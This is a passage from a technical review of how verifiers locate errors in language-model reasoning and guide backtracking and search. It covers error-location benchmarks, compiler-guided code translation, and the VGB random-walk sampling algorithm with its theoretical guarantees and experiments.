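Newer models have been tested on finding mistakes in much harder material. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to graduate-level and research-level physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, so the mistakes were ones that strong models had made naturally. Eight models, from the comparatively weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then looked for the first false step. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote solutions and checked them.

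Without the reference answer, the verifiers correctly located the first error in 26% of flawed solutions on average. They marked a later step in 21% and an earlier one in 15%, and found no error in the remaining 38%. A system that restarted at the marked step would remove the first error in about 41% of flawed solutions, which combines the exact and earlier cases. In another 21%, it would backtrack but keep the error.

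Live backtracking is harder still, because the verifier has to judge each step without the later ones. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the solutions one step at a time, the share of errors located exactly fell to 20% and the share missed rose to 42%. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from asking for a separate verdict at every step, which also creates more chances for false alarms.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Given whole solutions, Fable 5 detected an error in 73% of the flawed ones and passed 96% of the sound ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly every solution. The correct step to flag is also often unclear. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time, but on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted. On the 19 flawed solutions where the human labels, the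 AI labels and the final decision all matched, the verifiers' exact location rate rose to 38%.

The first false step isn't always the best restart point. Yeadon and colleagues marked the earliest false claim even if the solution later repaired it. In eight of the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the error was in an exploratory detour or was explicitly fixed. Going back to those steps would waste good work. The useful step to return to is the earliest error that the rest of the solution still depends on. Finding it requires judging an error's consequences, which Yeadon and colleagues deliberately left out of their labels.

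*PRISM-Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles with errors to find, reports that models often notice something is wrong but identify the error as the step that applies a faulty rule instead of the step that derived it. Restarting at the step that applies the rule would keep the faulty rule, as in the coat problem.

A high score for locating errors can also reflect a pattern in the test. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which records AI agents attempting scientific tasks, 68% of first errors occurred at the first tool call, partly because of how the test set up the runs. A method that always guessed that step would therefore score 68% without reading the runs.

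### Using later steps to find the source

In the coat problem, step 5 provides the evidence against step 2. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), on this kind of evidence. A language model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO breaks the two neighbouring steps into smaller pieces and checks again.

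The error may have started somewhere other than the place where the inconsistency survives. The method therefore lists at most five possible sources, rewrites each one, and repeats the checks to see whether the rewrite removes the local inconsistency. A model then uses those results to choose among the candidates. In the coat problem, replacing "30% off" with "28% off" at step 2 would make the later check pass, while rewriting step 5 would leave the false total in place.

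| First errors located exactly | Whole solution in one pass | Forward checks only | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Grade-school math, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| Grade-school math, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Medical reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 33.8% | 42.2% |

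The advantage is small or absent on short math problems. On medical reasoning it can be large, but with more false alarms. With Qwen2.5-32B, 98.7% of sound medical solutions passed in a single reading, compared with 71.1% with PRO. The advantage also depends on length. On an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, forward checking with Llama-3.3-70B scored 99% at the smallest size and 47% at the largest, while Wang and colleagues' method scored 98% and 57%.

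A live system could let the generator write a little further and use the later steps to choose a restart point. If the prefix was bad, the computation spent on those extra steps would be wasted, and they might still not expose the error. The theory of delayed scores, which is part of the work on random backtracking, addresses a related problem.

### Letting the verifier see earlier revisions

Choosing the restart point with a value verifier takes less compute. Suppose the verifier's predicted chances of success after each of five steps are 0.80, 0.78, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.04. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would stop the solution at step 5, but the largest drop is at step 3. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* uses such drops to choose where to restart, a method called *preemptive backtracking*.

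The method also shows the verifier the history of earlier revisions, which the authors call *in-context process supervision*. They report that this makes the verifier's predictions less uncertain with each round of backtracking. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the history could help. Suppose a prefix has an 80% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each new continuation succeeds half the time, and if it isn't, none does. After three failed continuations, the chance that the prefix is sound is

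$$\frac{0.8\times0.5^3}{0.8\times0.5^3+0.2}=\frac13.$$

A verifier that scores the prefix without considering the failed attempts would still give it the original 80%. Taking those failures into account lowers the estimate, which is a reason to backtrack further. The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises success. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, because three copies of the same failed continuation would provide no more evidence than one.

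The step with the largest fall in score may still not be the step with the error. In the coat problem, a verifier that missed the error in step 2 could show its largest fall at step 5, and the system would restart there.

### Telling the generator why a step failed

A score doesn't indicate what the generator should change. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that a verifier may find a violated requirement or a failing case, and that methods that only rank solutions discard this information. Its method keeps the best initial solution and uses the verifier's findings to guide new ones. A backtracking system can use feedback the same way, by adding the reason a step was rejected to the prompt before drawing a new one.

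Hu and colleagues' LogicTrack checks each step with a logic solver. The generator writes each step as the premises it uses, any background knowledge it adds, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into a formal language, and the solver Z3 looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. If Z3 can't decide, the step gets partial credit, because it may be valid but too complex for the solver.

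One of their puzzles uses invented animals: Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is cold. A rejected step argues that Alex can't be cold because zumpuses are dull. The conclusion is true, but dullness has nothing to do with it. After backtracking, the new step says that Alex is a yumpus, from which the answer follows. (This example comes from a model they had fine-tuned to write such corrections itself.)

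Across eight benchmarks, LogicTrack raised the average answer accuracy of seven models by 0.2 to 7.8 points. The share of solutions with a right answer and every step verified rose by 8 to 25 points. The solver therefore had more effect on whether the reasoning passed its own checks than on whether the answers were right. On tax-law questions, checking only the premises and background knowledge produced most of the gain in accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 60.3% without LogicTrack to 71.0% with that check alone and 73.2% with both checks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the premise check alone did slightly better than both together.

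These experiments varied the checks and the search method but kept the feedback, so they don't show how much of the gain came from explaining the failure and how much came from drawing again. Experiments with compilers separate these two effects.

### Compiler errors and wider restarts

A compiler can check code exactly and return an error message, usually with a line number. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) used small open-weight models to translate C into Rust and JavaScript into TypeScript. Their software pauses the generator at the end of a statement, block or function, converts the unfinished program into a form the compiler can read, and compiles it. If the check passes, the software saves the prefix. If it fails, the generator returns to the start of the statement and tries again with the error message in its prompt. If the same error keeps coming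 back, the generator returns to the start of the surrounding block, or of the whole function if there is no open block.

Widening matters because the line in the error message is often not the line that needs changing. In Rust, passing a value to a function can transfer ownership of it, after which the caller may no longer use it. In one example, a translation passes a message to a function and later prints it. The compiler accepts the function call but rejects the print statement. Rewriting the print statement can't recover the message, but passing a copy in the earlier call solves the problem. The prefix with the original call was valid code but could not lead to the required translation, just as the move 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 was valid but could not lead to 24.

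Zhou and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on 100 C programs with the same token budget. All versions could also revise finished programs.

| Version | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85% |
| No error messages during backtracking | 74% |
| Restart only at the latest statement | 79% |
| Abandon the attempt at the first error | 70% |

Removing the error messages cut the success rate on the first attempt from 44% to 21%, because redraws tended to repeat the same kind of error. Restricting restarts to one statement did not change the 44% first-attempt rate. Wider restarts fixed some errors with distant causes but sometimes threw away good code, and their six-point benefit appeared only after further revision.

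Errors were easier to fix when they were close to the reported line. Among C programs that the ordinary method failed to translate in one attempt, backtracking successfully translated 50% of those that seemed to need changes only on the reported lines and 30% of those that seemed to need changes only elsewhere. These groups were small, with 12 and 27 programs. Zhou and colleagues inferred the necessary changes from what the model edited in its next attempt. The pattern was similar for JavaScript, though only two programs were in the second group.

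Over the full set of 300 C programs, the method raised the compile rate from 72.3% to 82.0% compared with revising finished programs, and used fewer tokens. But the compiler checks only that the code is valid Rust, not that it behaves like the original C program. With the method, 8.3% of translations passed all the behaviour tests, compared with 9.3% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

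Other systems for code choose the restart point differently. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, ROCODE uses program analysis to trigger backtracking and returns either to the line in the error message or to the statement where the generator was most uncertain. SemGuard uses a trained verifier to judge the meaning of each line, so it can in principle catch mistakes in code that compiles. But like other learned scorers, the verifier can miss mistakes and flag correct lines.

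### Making the redraw different

Restarting in the right place doesn't help if the generator writes the same step again. At temperature 0 with the same prompt, it will repeat the step, apart from small technical variations. At temperature 1, if the failed step has probability $q$, the chance that eight independent redraws all repeat it is $q^8$, which is 0.4% when $q$ is 0.5 and 43% when $q$ is 0.9.

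A higher temperature helps by flattening the probabilities. If the generator is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and the chance that eight retries all pick the likelier token falls from 43% to 10%. The higher temperature also flattens the probabilities for every other token choice in the step, including those the generator was getting right, so the new step may contain new mistakes.

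Another option is to exclude the failed step from the redraw. Suppose the generator gives the failed step a probability of 90%, the correct step 2%, and various other wrong steps 8%. An ordinary redraw produces the correct step one time in fifty, but excluding the failed step raises this to one in five. Redrawing until the text changes, as Tyen and colleagues did, gives the same odds but wastes tokens on copies of the failed step. Four out of five new steps are still wrong, so the verifier has to identify the correct one.

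The same mistake can also reappear in different wording. A rule that excludes exact copies of "8 × 12 = 86" would still allow "multiplying 8 by 12 gives 86". After each finished attempt, *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) deletes whole groups of prefixes that it has already explored heavily, which pushes the generator towards a different overall plan. ROCODE lowers the probability of failed paths instead of removing them, which is safer after a false alarm because the generator can still return to a path that was correct.

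Feedback can do more than either method, because it can make the correct step more likely relative to the wrong alternatives. It can also mislead the generator if the reason it gives is false. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven verifiers a wrong reference answer presented as correct, the verifiers flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a particular step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Those explanations would have given a generator a specific, plausible reason to change a correct step.

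Compiler errors also provide a practical test of whether a redraw is really new. In Zhou and colleagues' translation task, 7% of JavaScript programs passed whether the model made one attempt at each or 32 independent attempts, apparently because it kept leaving out the same type information. Their backtracking rule compares the redraws' error messages. If the same message keeps returning, the software treats the redraws as repeats of one failure, however different the code looks, and moves the restart point further back.

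## Backtracking at random to survive errors in the scores

The triggers described so far turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, so if the verifier misjudges a prefix, the system makes the same wrong decision every time the generator reaches it. A system can instead backtrack at random, with a probability that depends on the scores. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that a random walk of this kind can tolerate large errors in the scores of unfinished solutions, as long as the scores of finished ones are exact. They named the algorithm VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking.

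### What a step verifier saves and what it distorts

Two of the same researchers had already studied a simpler form of backtracking in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025), which counts how often an algorithm has to call the generator with and without a step verifier. In the paper's simplest example, the generator writes D random bits and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing whole strings until one is right takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls on average. A perfect verifier that rejects each wrong bit immediately reduces the average to $2D$. For 20 bits, the number of calls falls from about 21 million to 40.

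They also found that checking each step with a verifier can change how often the generator produces each acceptable output. Suppose a three-bit string is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. A verifier that only checks whether a prefix can still lead to an acceptable string will pass any first and second bit. After 11, it rejects another 1, so the third bit must be 0. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and the other six acceptable strings an eighth of the time each, although the generator writes all seven equally often without the verifier.

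Botta and colleagues added backtracking for trained verifiers, which make mistakes. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the software deletes the last B tokens, replaces them with the generator's most likely tokens and continues generating. It can backtrack up to Q times per string. They tested this on bracket sequences, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. With Q = 4 and B = 6, the method raised accuracy from 33% to 92% when starting from prefixes that had led a small model into errors.

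They then had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, write test cases for a short Python function. With the trained verifier, the number of distinct correct test cases rose from 66.0% to 71.4% of the number requested. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%. A perfect rule-based verifier reached only 71.9%, so the generator was probably the main limit. But raising B from 4 to 10 cut the trained verifier's result to 62.2%. VGB replaces these hand-picked settings with a probability calculated from the scores.

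### The distribution to aim for

Rohatgi and colleagues set out to draw solutions with the right frequencies, which is a stricter goal than finding one good solution. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator answers problem x with solution y, which has H steps, and let $\tau(x,y) \ge 0$ be its final reward. The target distribution is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y).$$

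If τ is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the generator's output with every wrong solution removed. A correct solution that the generator produces twice as often as another stays twice as common. For graded rewards r, τ can be set to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly.

The value of a prefix now becomes its expected final reward when the generator writes the rest:

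$$V^\star(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(x, y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\bigr],$$

where $y_{1:h}$ stands for the first h steps. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the same chance of success as before.

Sampling helps keep the variety of the generator's answers. It can also find the best solution when always choosing the step with the highest value would miss it, which can happen even when the values are exact. In a ten-bit version of an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes random bits. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last five bits are all zero, and nothing otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always earns 1/16. Starting with 0 therefore has a value of 1/32 and starting with 1 a value of 1/16, so a greedy search starts with 1 and earns 1/16. Sampling from the target starts with 0 a third of the time and then always earns 1.

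*Step-by-step rejection sampling* draws from the target one step at a time. The generator proposes a step, and the software accepts it with a probability proportional to the value of the new prefix. Since the average value of all possible next prefixes equals the value of the current one, each step ends up with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V^\star(x, y_{1:h})}{V^\star(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

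Multiplying these over all H steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves exactly the target, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$ divided by the value of the problem alone.

Suppose the generator writes a string of symbols, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the string is correct if it contains no c. With exact values, step-by-step sampling rejects every c and picks a and b equally often.

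### How small errors grow with length

A real verifier gives only an estimate $\hat V$ of the value. In the a, b, c example, suppose it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10% and is otherwise exact. Step-by-step sampling then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

In a 100-symbol string, this adds about 2.4 a's, which is hard to notice when the random variation (one standard deviation) is 5. In a 10,000-symbol string it adds 238, when the random variation is only 50, so almost every string has too many. The bias grows in proportion to the length H, but the random variation grows only with the square root of H. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for an overrating of ε, the *total variation distance* from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is at least of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$,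 until it reaches a constant. Every string still avoids c, so a test of correctness would not reveal the problem.

Their other example involves a score that arrives one step late. The generator writes random bits, and each 1 multiplies the final reward τ by e (about 2.72), so each bit in the target distribution is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The verifier gives each prefix the score of the prefix one bit shorter. No score is wrong by more than a factor of two, but the two continuations of any prefix get equal scores. Step-by-step sampling therefore chooses each with probability 1/2, and a 100-bit string has about 50 ones instead of 73.

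The late score still shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a method can use this information only if it can delete that bit.

### The algorithm line by line

VGB treats all possible prefixes as nodes in a tree. A prefix's parent is the same prefix without its last step, and its children extend it by one step. The algorithm moves up and down this tree at random.

1. Start from the empty prefix, which contains only the problem.
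2. Give the move back to the parent a weight equal to the current prefix's own score, $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$. At the empty prefix, this weight is zero.
3. Give the move to each child a weight equal to the generator's probability of that step times the child's score. A finished solution has no children. Its own score is the exact final reward, if that is available.
4. With probability 1/2, stay put. Otherwise, choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
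5. After T rounds, return the current prefix if it is a finished solution, and start over if it isn't.

Staying put half the time is a technical device that makes the walk settle into a stable long-run distribution. When the walk does move, it backtracks with probability

$$\frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) + \sum_{y_{h+1}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h+1})}.$$

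Suppose a prefix has two equally likely children with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weight for going back is the prefix's own score. If that score is 0.2, the weights add up to 0.4, so when the walk moves, it goes back 50% of the time, to the higher-scoring child 37.5% of the time, and to the lower-scoring child 12.5% of the time. If the verifier overrates the prefix at 0.6, the weights add up to 0.8 and the walk goes back 75% of the time it moves.

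A higher score on a prefix makes the walk more likely to backtrack from it. This makes up for the fact that the same high score also makes the walk move there too often from the parent.

The method also gets some guidance from the late scores in the random-bit example. Midway through a string, a prefix ending in 1 has the same score as its sibling ending in 0, but its children have higher scores. Given the weights, the walk backtracks 41% of the time after a 1 and 65% of the time after a 0, so it is more likely to delete the worse bit.

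Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes don't bias the finished solutions, as long as those scores are positive. The link between each prefix and its parent has a fixed weight, equal to the probability that the generator writes that prefix from scratch times the prefix's score. At every prefix, VGB chooses among the links in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution has only one link, whose weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$ when the final reward is exact. Finished solutions therefore appear in the target's proportions. But a score of zero removes a link and may cut off correct solutions.

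### What the theorems guarantee

The long-run argument doesn't show how long the walk takes. The stronger of the two theorems by Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that final rewards are exact and that every other score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_V} \le \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^\star(x, y_{1:h})} \le 1+\varepsilon_V.$$

Then, for any chosen accuracy δ, it is enough to run

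$$T = \tilde O\bigl(H^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4\log(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

rounds, where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The walk ends at a finished solution with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon_V)H)$, and in those cases its distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target.

The accuracy δ can be as small as one likes, even if the verifier never improves, but a poor verifier makes the search take longer. Scores within 20% of the truth roughly double the bound on the number of rounds, and scores within a factor of two multiply it by 16. A persistent false alarm, like the one on the base-3 conversion, would increase the bound much more. If the verifier scored a prefix at a hundredth of its true value, the bound would grow by a factor of 100 million.

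Many runs end partway through a solution and have to be repeated, which brings the total time to about $H^3$. Making the walk stay longer at finished solutions reduces this to about $H^2$.

Exact final rewards are realistic when a program can check the result, as with a formal proof, but not for a maths problem whose answer nobody knows. If an outcome reward model supplies the final score instead, the walk's long-run distribution gives more weight to answers that model scores highly, including wrong ones.

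The other theorem does without exact final rewards and limits the errors only on average. For every length h, it assumes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V^\star}\right] \le 1+\varepsilon_V \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{V^\star}{\hat V}\right] \le 1+\varepsilon_V,$$

with both averages taken over prefixes from the target distribution. The algorithm runs for $T = \tilde O(H^5(1+\varepsilon_V)^6\delta^{-4})$ rounds and returns the prefix from a randomly chosen round. If $\hat\pi$ is the resulting distribution, then

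$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y)} > \frac{48H(1+\varepsilon_V)^2}{\delta}\right] \le \delta.$$

Except for solutions making up a fraction δ of the target, each solution's probability falls below its target probability by at most the stated factor. This is a much weaker guarantee. With ten steps, $\varepsilon_V = 0.5$ and δ = 0.1, the factor is 10,800, and the formula for T gives over ten billion rounds even without the omitted constants. Rohatgi and colleagues didn't try to optimise these powers of H. The theorem matters mainly because the factor grows in proportion to the length rather than exponentially, so running VGB repeatedly and keeping the best result can in principle match the target's average reward.

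### Which verifier errors are too much

The assumptions limit relative errors, which is demanding. Suppose only one 40-bit string is correct. After 20 correct bits, the true value is about one in a million. A verifier that gives zero to every prefix of up to 20 bits is never wrong by more than a millionth, but it doesn't help find the first 20 bits. Any method would need on the order of a million guesses to find them.

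Where the errors occur also matters, because a verifier can be nearly perfect on average over the prefixes that the generator usually writes, yet useless on the rare ones that lead to a correct answer. Rohatgi and colleagues showed with a constructed example that no algorithm can reliably sample from the target distribution when the verifier is guaranteed to be accurate only on this kind of average. This matters in practice because a common way to train a value verifier is to minimise squared error on the generator's own solutions, which doesn't directly control relative errors or errors on rare prefixes.

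One possible repair is to add a small constant to every score. Suppose the generator solves a problem 5% of the time and every score is within 0.01 of the true value, which is a fifth of that success rate. Adding 0.01 to every score then satisfies the average-error assumption with $\varepsilon_V = 0.4$. It also keeps a correct prefix from having a score of zero. This repair requires an estimate of the generator's success rate on that problem.

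### The Sinclair-Jerrum walk

The idea of using a random walk to correct bad estimates comes from theoretical computer science. In 1989 Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum studied how to pick a random solution to a constraint problem when one can only estimate the number of solutions. A typical example is satisfiability, where the task is to set true-or-false variables so that a logical formula is true.

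A procedure can set the variables one at a time, choosing true or false in proportion to the estimated number of solutions that remain after each choice, but small errors in these estimates build up, as in the a, b, c example. Sinclair and Jerrum let the procedure undo its latest choice at random. They showed that it could then sample solutions almost uniformly, even with rough estimates.

Their walk is the special case of VGB in which the generator picks every step with equal probability and the reward is 0 or 1. The value of a prefix is then the fraction of its completions that are correct, so estimating a value is the same as estimating a count. The proof of the stronger VGB theorem closely follows theirs. It measures how easily the walk crosses from one part of the tree to another, since a bottleneck would trap the walk. When errors are small only on average, bottlenecks can occur in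 some places, so Rohatgi and colleagues used newer tools for slowly mixing walks.

### Experiments on strings, brackets and code

The version of VGB in the experiments stops at the first finished solution it reaches and never stays in place between moves. This saves time, but Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the results, so the theorems don't strictly cover this version. They compared it mainly with step-by-step rejection sampling.

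In one experiment, small networks were trained to estimate the values for strings of 5 to 10 symbols, each an a, b or c. VGB's output was closer to the target than the output of step-by-step sampling, and the gap widened as the strings got longer.

Another synthetic task produced the same delay in the score, this time with a trained verifier. Each string consisted of segments of four or five bits. The last bit of a segment was fixed by whether the other bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and it had to be 0. The second-to-last bit therefore determined whether the segment was correct, but its effect was obvious only one bit later. The networks learned to score complete segments well before they learned to score that second-to-last bit. During this stage of training, step-by-step sampling had about a 50% chance of getting each segment right, or roughly one in a thousand for ten segments.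 VGB found correct strings in less wall-clock time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with string length.

The bracket task uses a small language model trained on sequences in which 80% of the brackets were square. The model writes 17-symbol completions of a prefix made only of round brackets. The table gives results for 3,000 completions per method, with a trained verifier and no exact final rewards.

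| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step rejection sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each symbol | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each 8-symbol block | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |

Choosing the best candidate for each symbol was slightly more accurate than VGB but kept producing the same few strings. VGB was highly accurate and produced varied strings, but it took 23 times as many moves as step-by-step sampling. The momentum version of VGB reverses direction less often, which removed most of the extra moves.

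Whether the extra moves are worthwhile depends on the goal. If a program can check finished strings and any valid string is acceptable, restarting step-by-step sampling until it succeeds would take about 29 moves on average at these rates, compared with about 420 for VGB.

The evidence for VGB is stronger when outputs must appear with the right frequencies. Rohatgi and colleagues tested 12 bracket prefixes, this time with exact final rewards, and compared where opening brackets appeared with where they should appear. VGB had a lower error than step-by-step sampling on every prefix, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. But discarding wrong strings from the plain generator gives exactly the right distribution, and this took only about 45% more moves than VGB on average. The difference in moves was small because the strings were short and the generator was right 1–10% of the time. The momentum version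 of VGB matched the frequencies only about as well as step-by-step sampling did.

In the Python task from Botta and colleagues, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to write one valid test case of at most 32 tokens, and a program supplied the exact final reward. VGB matched the target's mix of test-case lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with 24% lower error. Differences in the types of data used and in variety were too small to distinguish from chance. VGB was also more accurate when the verifier used information from the whole partial answer, but not when it used only the model's internal state at the latest token.

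A final task needed no trained verifier. The same small model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The usual method forbids tokens containing the letter, which can lead the model into sentences with no natural ending. One output included the misspelling "hamburgars". VGB scored any prefix without an "e" as $\alpha^{H-h}$ and all others as zero, where α is a rough guess at the chance of avoiding the letter at each token. If the generator's chance of an allowed next token is q, the walk backtracks with probability α/(α + q). With α = 0.3, this is 25% when q is 0.9 and 86% when q is 0.05, so the walk backtracks most often where the generator is least likely to avoid an "e". For a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method.

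### The cost of wandering

VGB is slow even with a perfect verifier. When the scores are exact, the children's weights add up to the prefix's own score, so the walk is as likely to remove a symbol as to add one. Reaching length $H$ therefore takes $H^2$ moves on average, not counting rounds in which the walk stays put. For 17 symbols that is 289 moves, not far below the 393 in the bracket experiment.

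A fifty-step solution would take 2,500 moves, of which 1,275 write a new step and the rest delete one. The simpler method of redrawing only wrong steps needed about 53 written steps in the earlier calculation, which also assumed a perfect verifier. VGB does the extra work to protect against bad scores even when the scores are good. Each move may also require drawing and scoring several candidate steps. For the two tasks with large vocabularies, the software drew 32 candidate tokens at every move.

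### Later work and the missing maths tests

None of these experiments uses a mathematical reasoning benchmark, and all of them use very small generators. Later research has done more to extend the theory than to test it on such benchmarks or with larger generators. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) adapts VGB to systems that produce images or robot movements by gradually removing noise. These systems backtrack by adding some noise again. This version also keeps the correct target when intermediate scores are wrong, as long as the final reward is exact and the steps that add and remove noise match each other. In image generation and multi-robot planning, results kept improving with more computation.

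*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) asks how to reach one correct solution in as few steps as possible, and shows that VGB fits into its general model of search. The best strategy in this model never has to undo more than the latest step. It keeps one prefix and draws children from it until one has a shorter expected distance to the goal, then moves to that child permanently. This requires accurate estimates of the number of steps left. If an adversary can change each estimate by a small percentage, no efficient method works in general. One likely reason is that a 2% error can hide the progress from a useful step, which might only shorten the distance from 100 to 99. On the Game of 24, a reasoning task, a practical version of the paper's algorithm solved 81% of problems, compared with 74% for a standard tree search, and used about 20% fewer tokens. The experiment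 did not test VGB.

The closest work with real maths benchmarks is *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It proves a stronger guarantee for particle methods, which extend many prefixes in parallel and so avoid VGB's long sequence of moves. On most problems in MATH500, a particle method with 32 prefixes was more accurate than best-of-32. Yet verifiers with larger errors, by the theory's measure, often led to more correct answers. The theory correctly predicted how closely the method matched a target distribution in a controlled task, but it didn't predict accuracy in maths.

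## Search over many partial solutions at once

When a system extends several prefixes at once, it can stop extending one that scores poorly and spend the computation on the others instead of backtracking. The prefixes it is extending at any moment are called the *frontier*, and search methods differ mainly in how they use scores to decide which prefixes stay in it.

Suppose that in a Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the generator has written four different first moves and the verifier has assigned them the invented scores below. Only 13 − 9 = 4 can still lead to 24. The two moves with higher scores are legal but cannot reach 24, and the last move is a miscalculation. The system can generate only four second moves, and the last three columns show how many of them, on average, follow each first move under three selection rules.

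| First move | Score | Beam search keeping two | Sampling in proportion to scores | Softmax sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 13 − 4 = 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

### Beam search

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of top-scoring prefixes, discards the rest, and draws the same number of next steps from each one kept. In the example it keeps two prefixes and draws two steps from each. Tran and colleagues ran it as a baseline, keeping the best eight of 32 prefixes and drawing four steps from each.

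Beam search, like choosing among siblings, needs no threshold. But it also compares prefixes that have little in common, so an overrated prefix can take computation from a sound but unrelated one. In the table, beam search keeps both dead ends and drops the winning move.

*Diverse verifier tree search* (DVTS) limits this damage by splitting the budget into separate beam searches. Tran and colleagues used four searches with eight prefixes each. A prefix that the verifier scores too highly can displace only other prefixes in its own search. However, a search full of bad prefixes keeps using its quarter of the budget.

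### Particle filtering

*Particle filtering*, a form of *sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC), replaces the ranking with a lottery. Engineers have long used it to locate robots from noisy sensor readings. Applied to language models, each prefix is a *particle*, and a group of N particles goes through the same round again and again:

1. The generator adds one step to every particle.
2. The verifier scores the new prefixes, and the software turns each score into a weight.
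3. The software draws N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. These become the next frontier.

The draw at the end of each round is called *particle resampling*. It copies some prefixes and drops others but, unlike a redraw, generates no new text. Copies of the same prefix soon diverge because the generator samples their next steps separately.

If the weights equal the scores in the table, the winning move has a 20% chance in each of the four draws, so it survives with probability $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. The draws can also miss the top-scoring prefix, with probability $0.55^4$, or 9%. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) lists several less random schemes. One of them, *systematic resampling*, gives each particle its average number of copies, rounded up or down. The top-scoring prefix then always keeps one or two copies, and the winning move survives 80% of the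 time.

In later rounds, the usual weight for a value score is the new score divided by the old one:

$$w_h = \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Suppose the winning move continues with 10 − 4 = 6 and its score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, while the score for a continuation of 4 + 9 = 13 falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Dividing each new score by the old one gives weights of 2 and 0.5. A prefix that scored 0.9 in the previous round already has extra copies because of that score, so weighting it by the full score again would count the same evidence twice.

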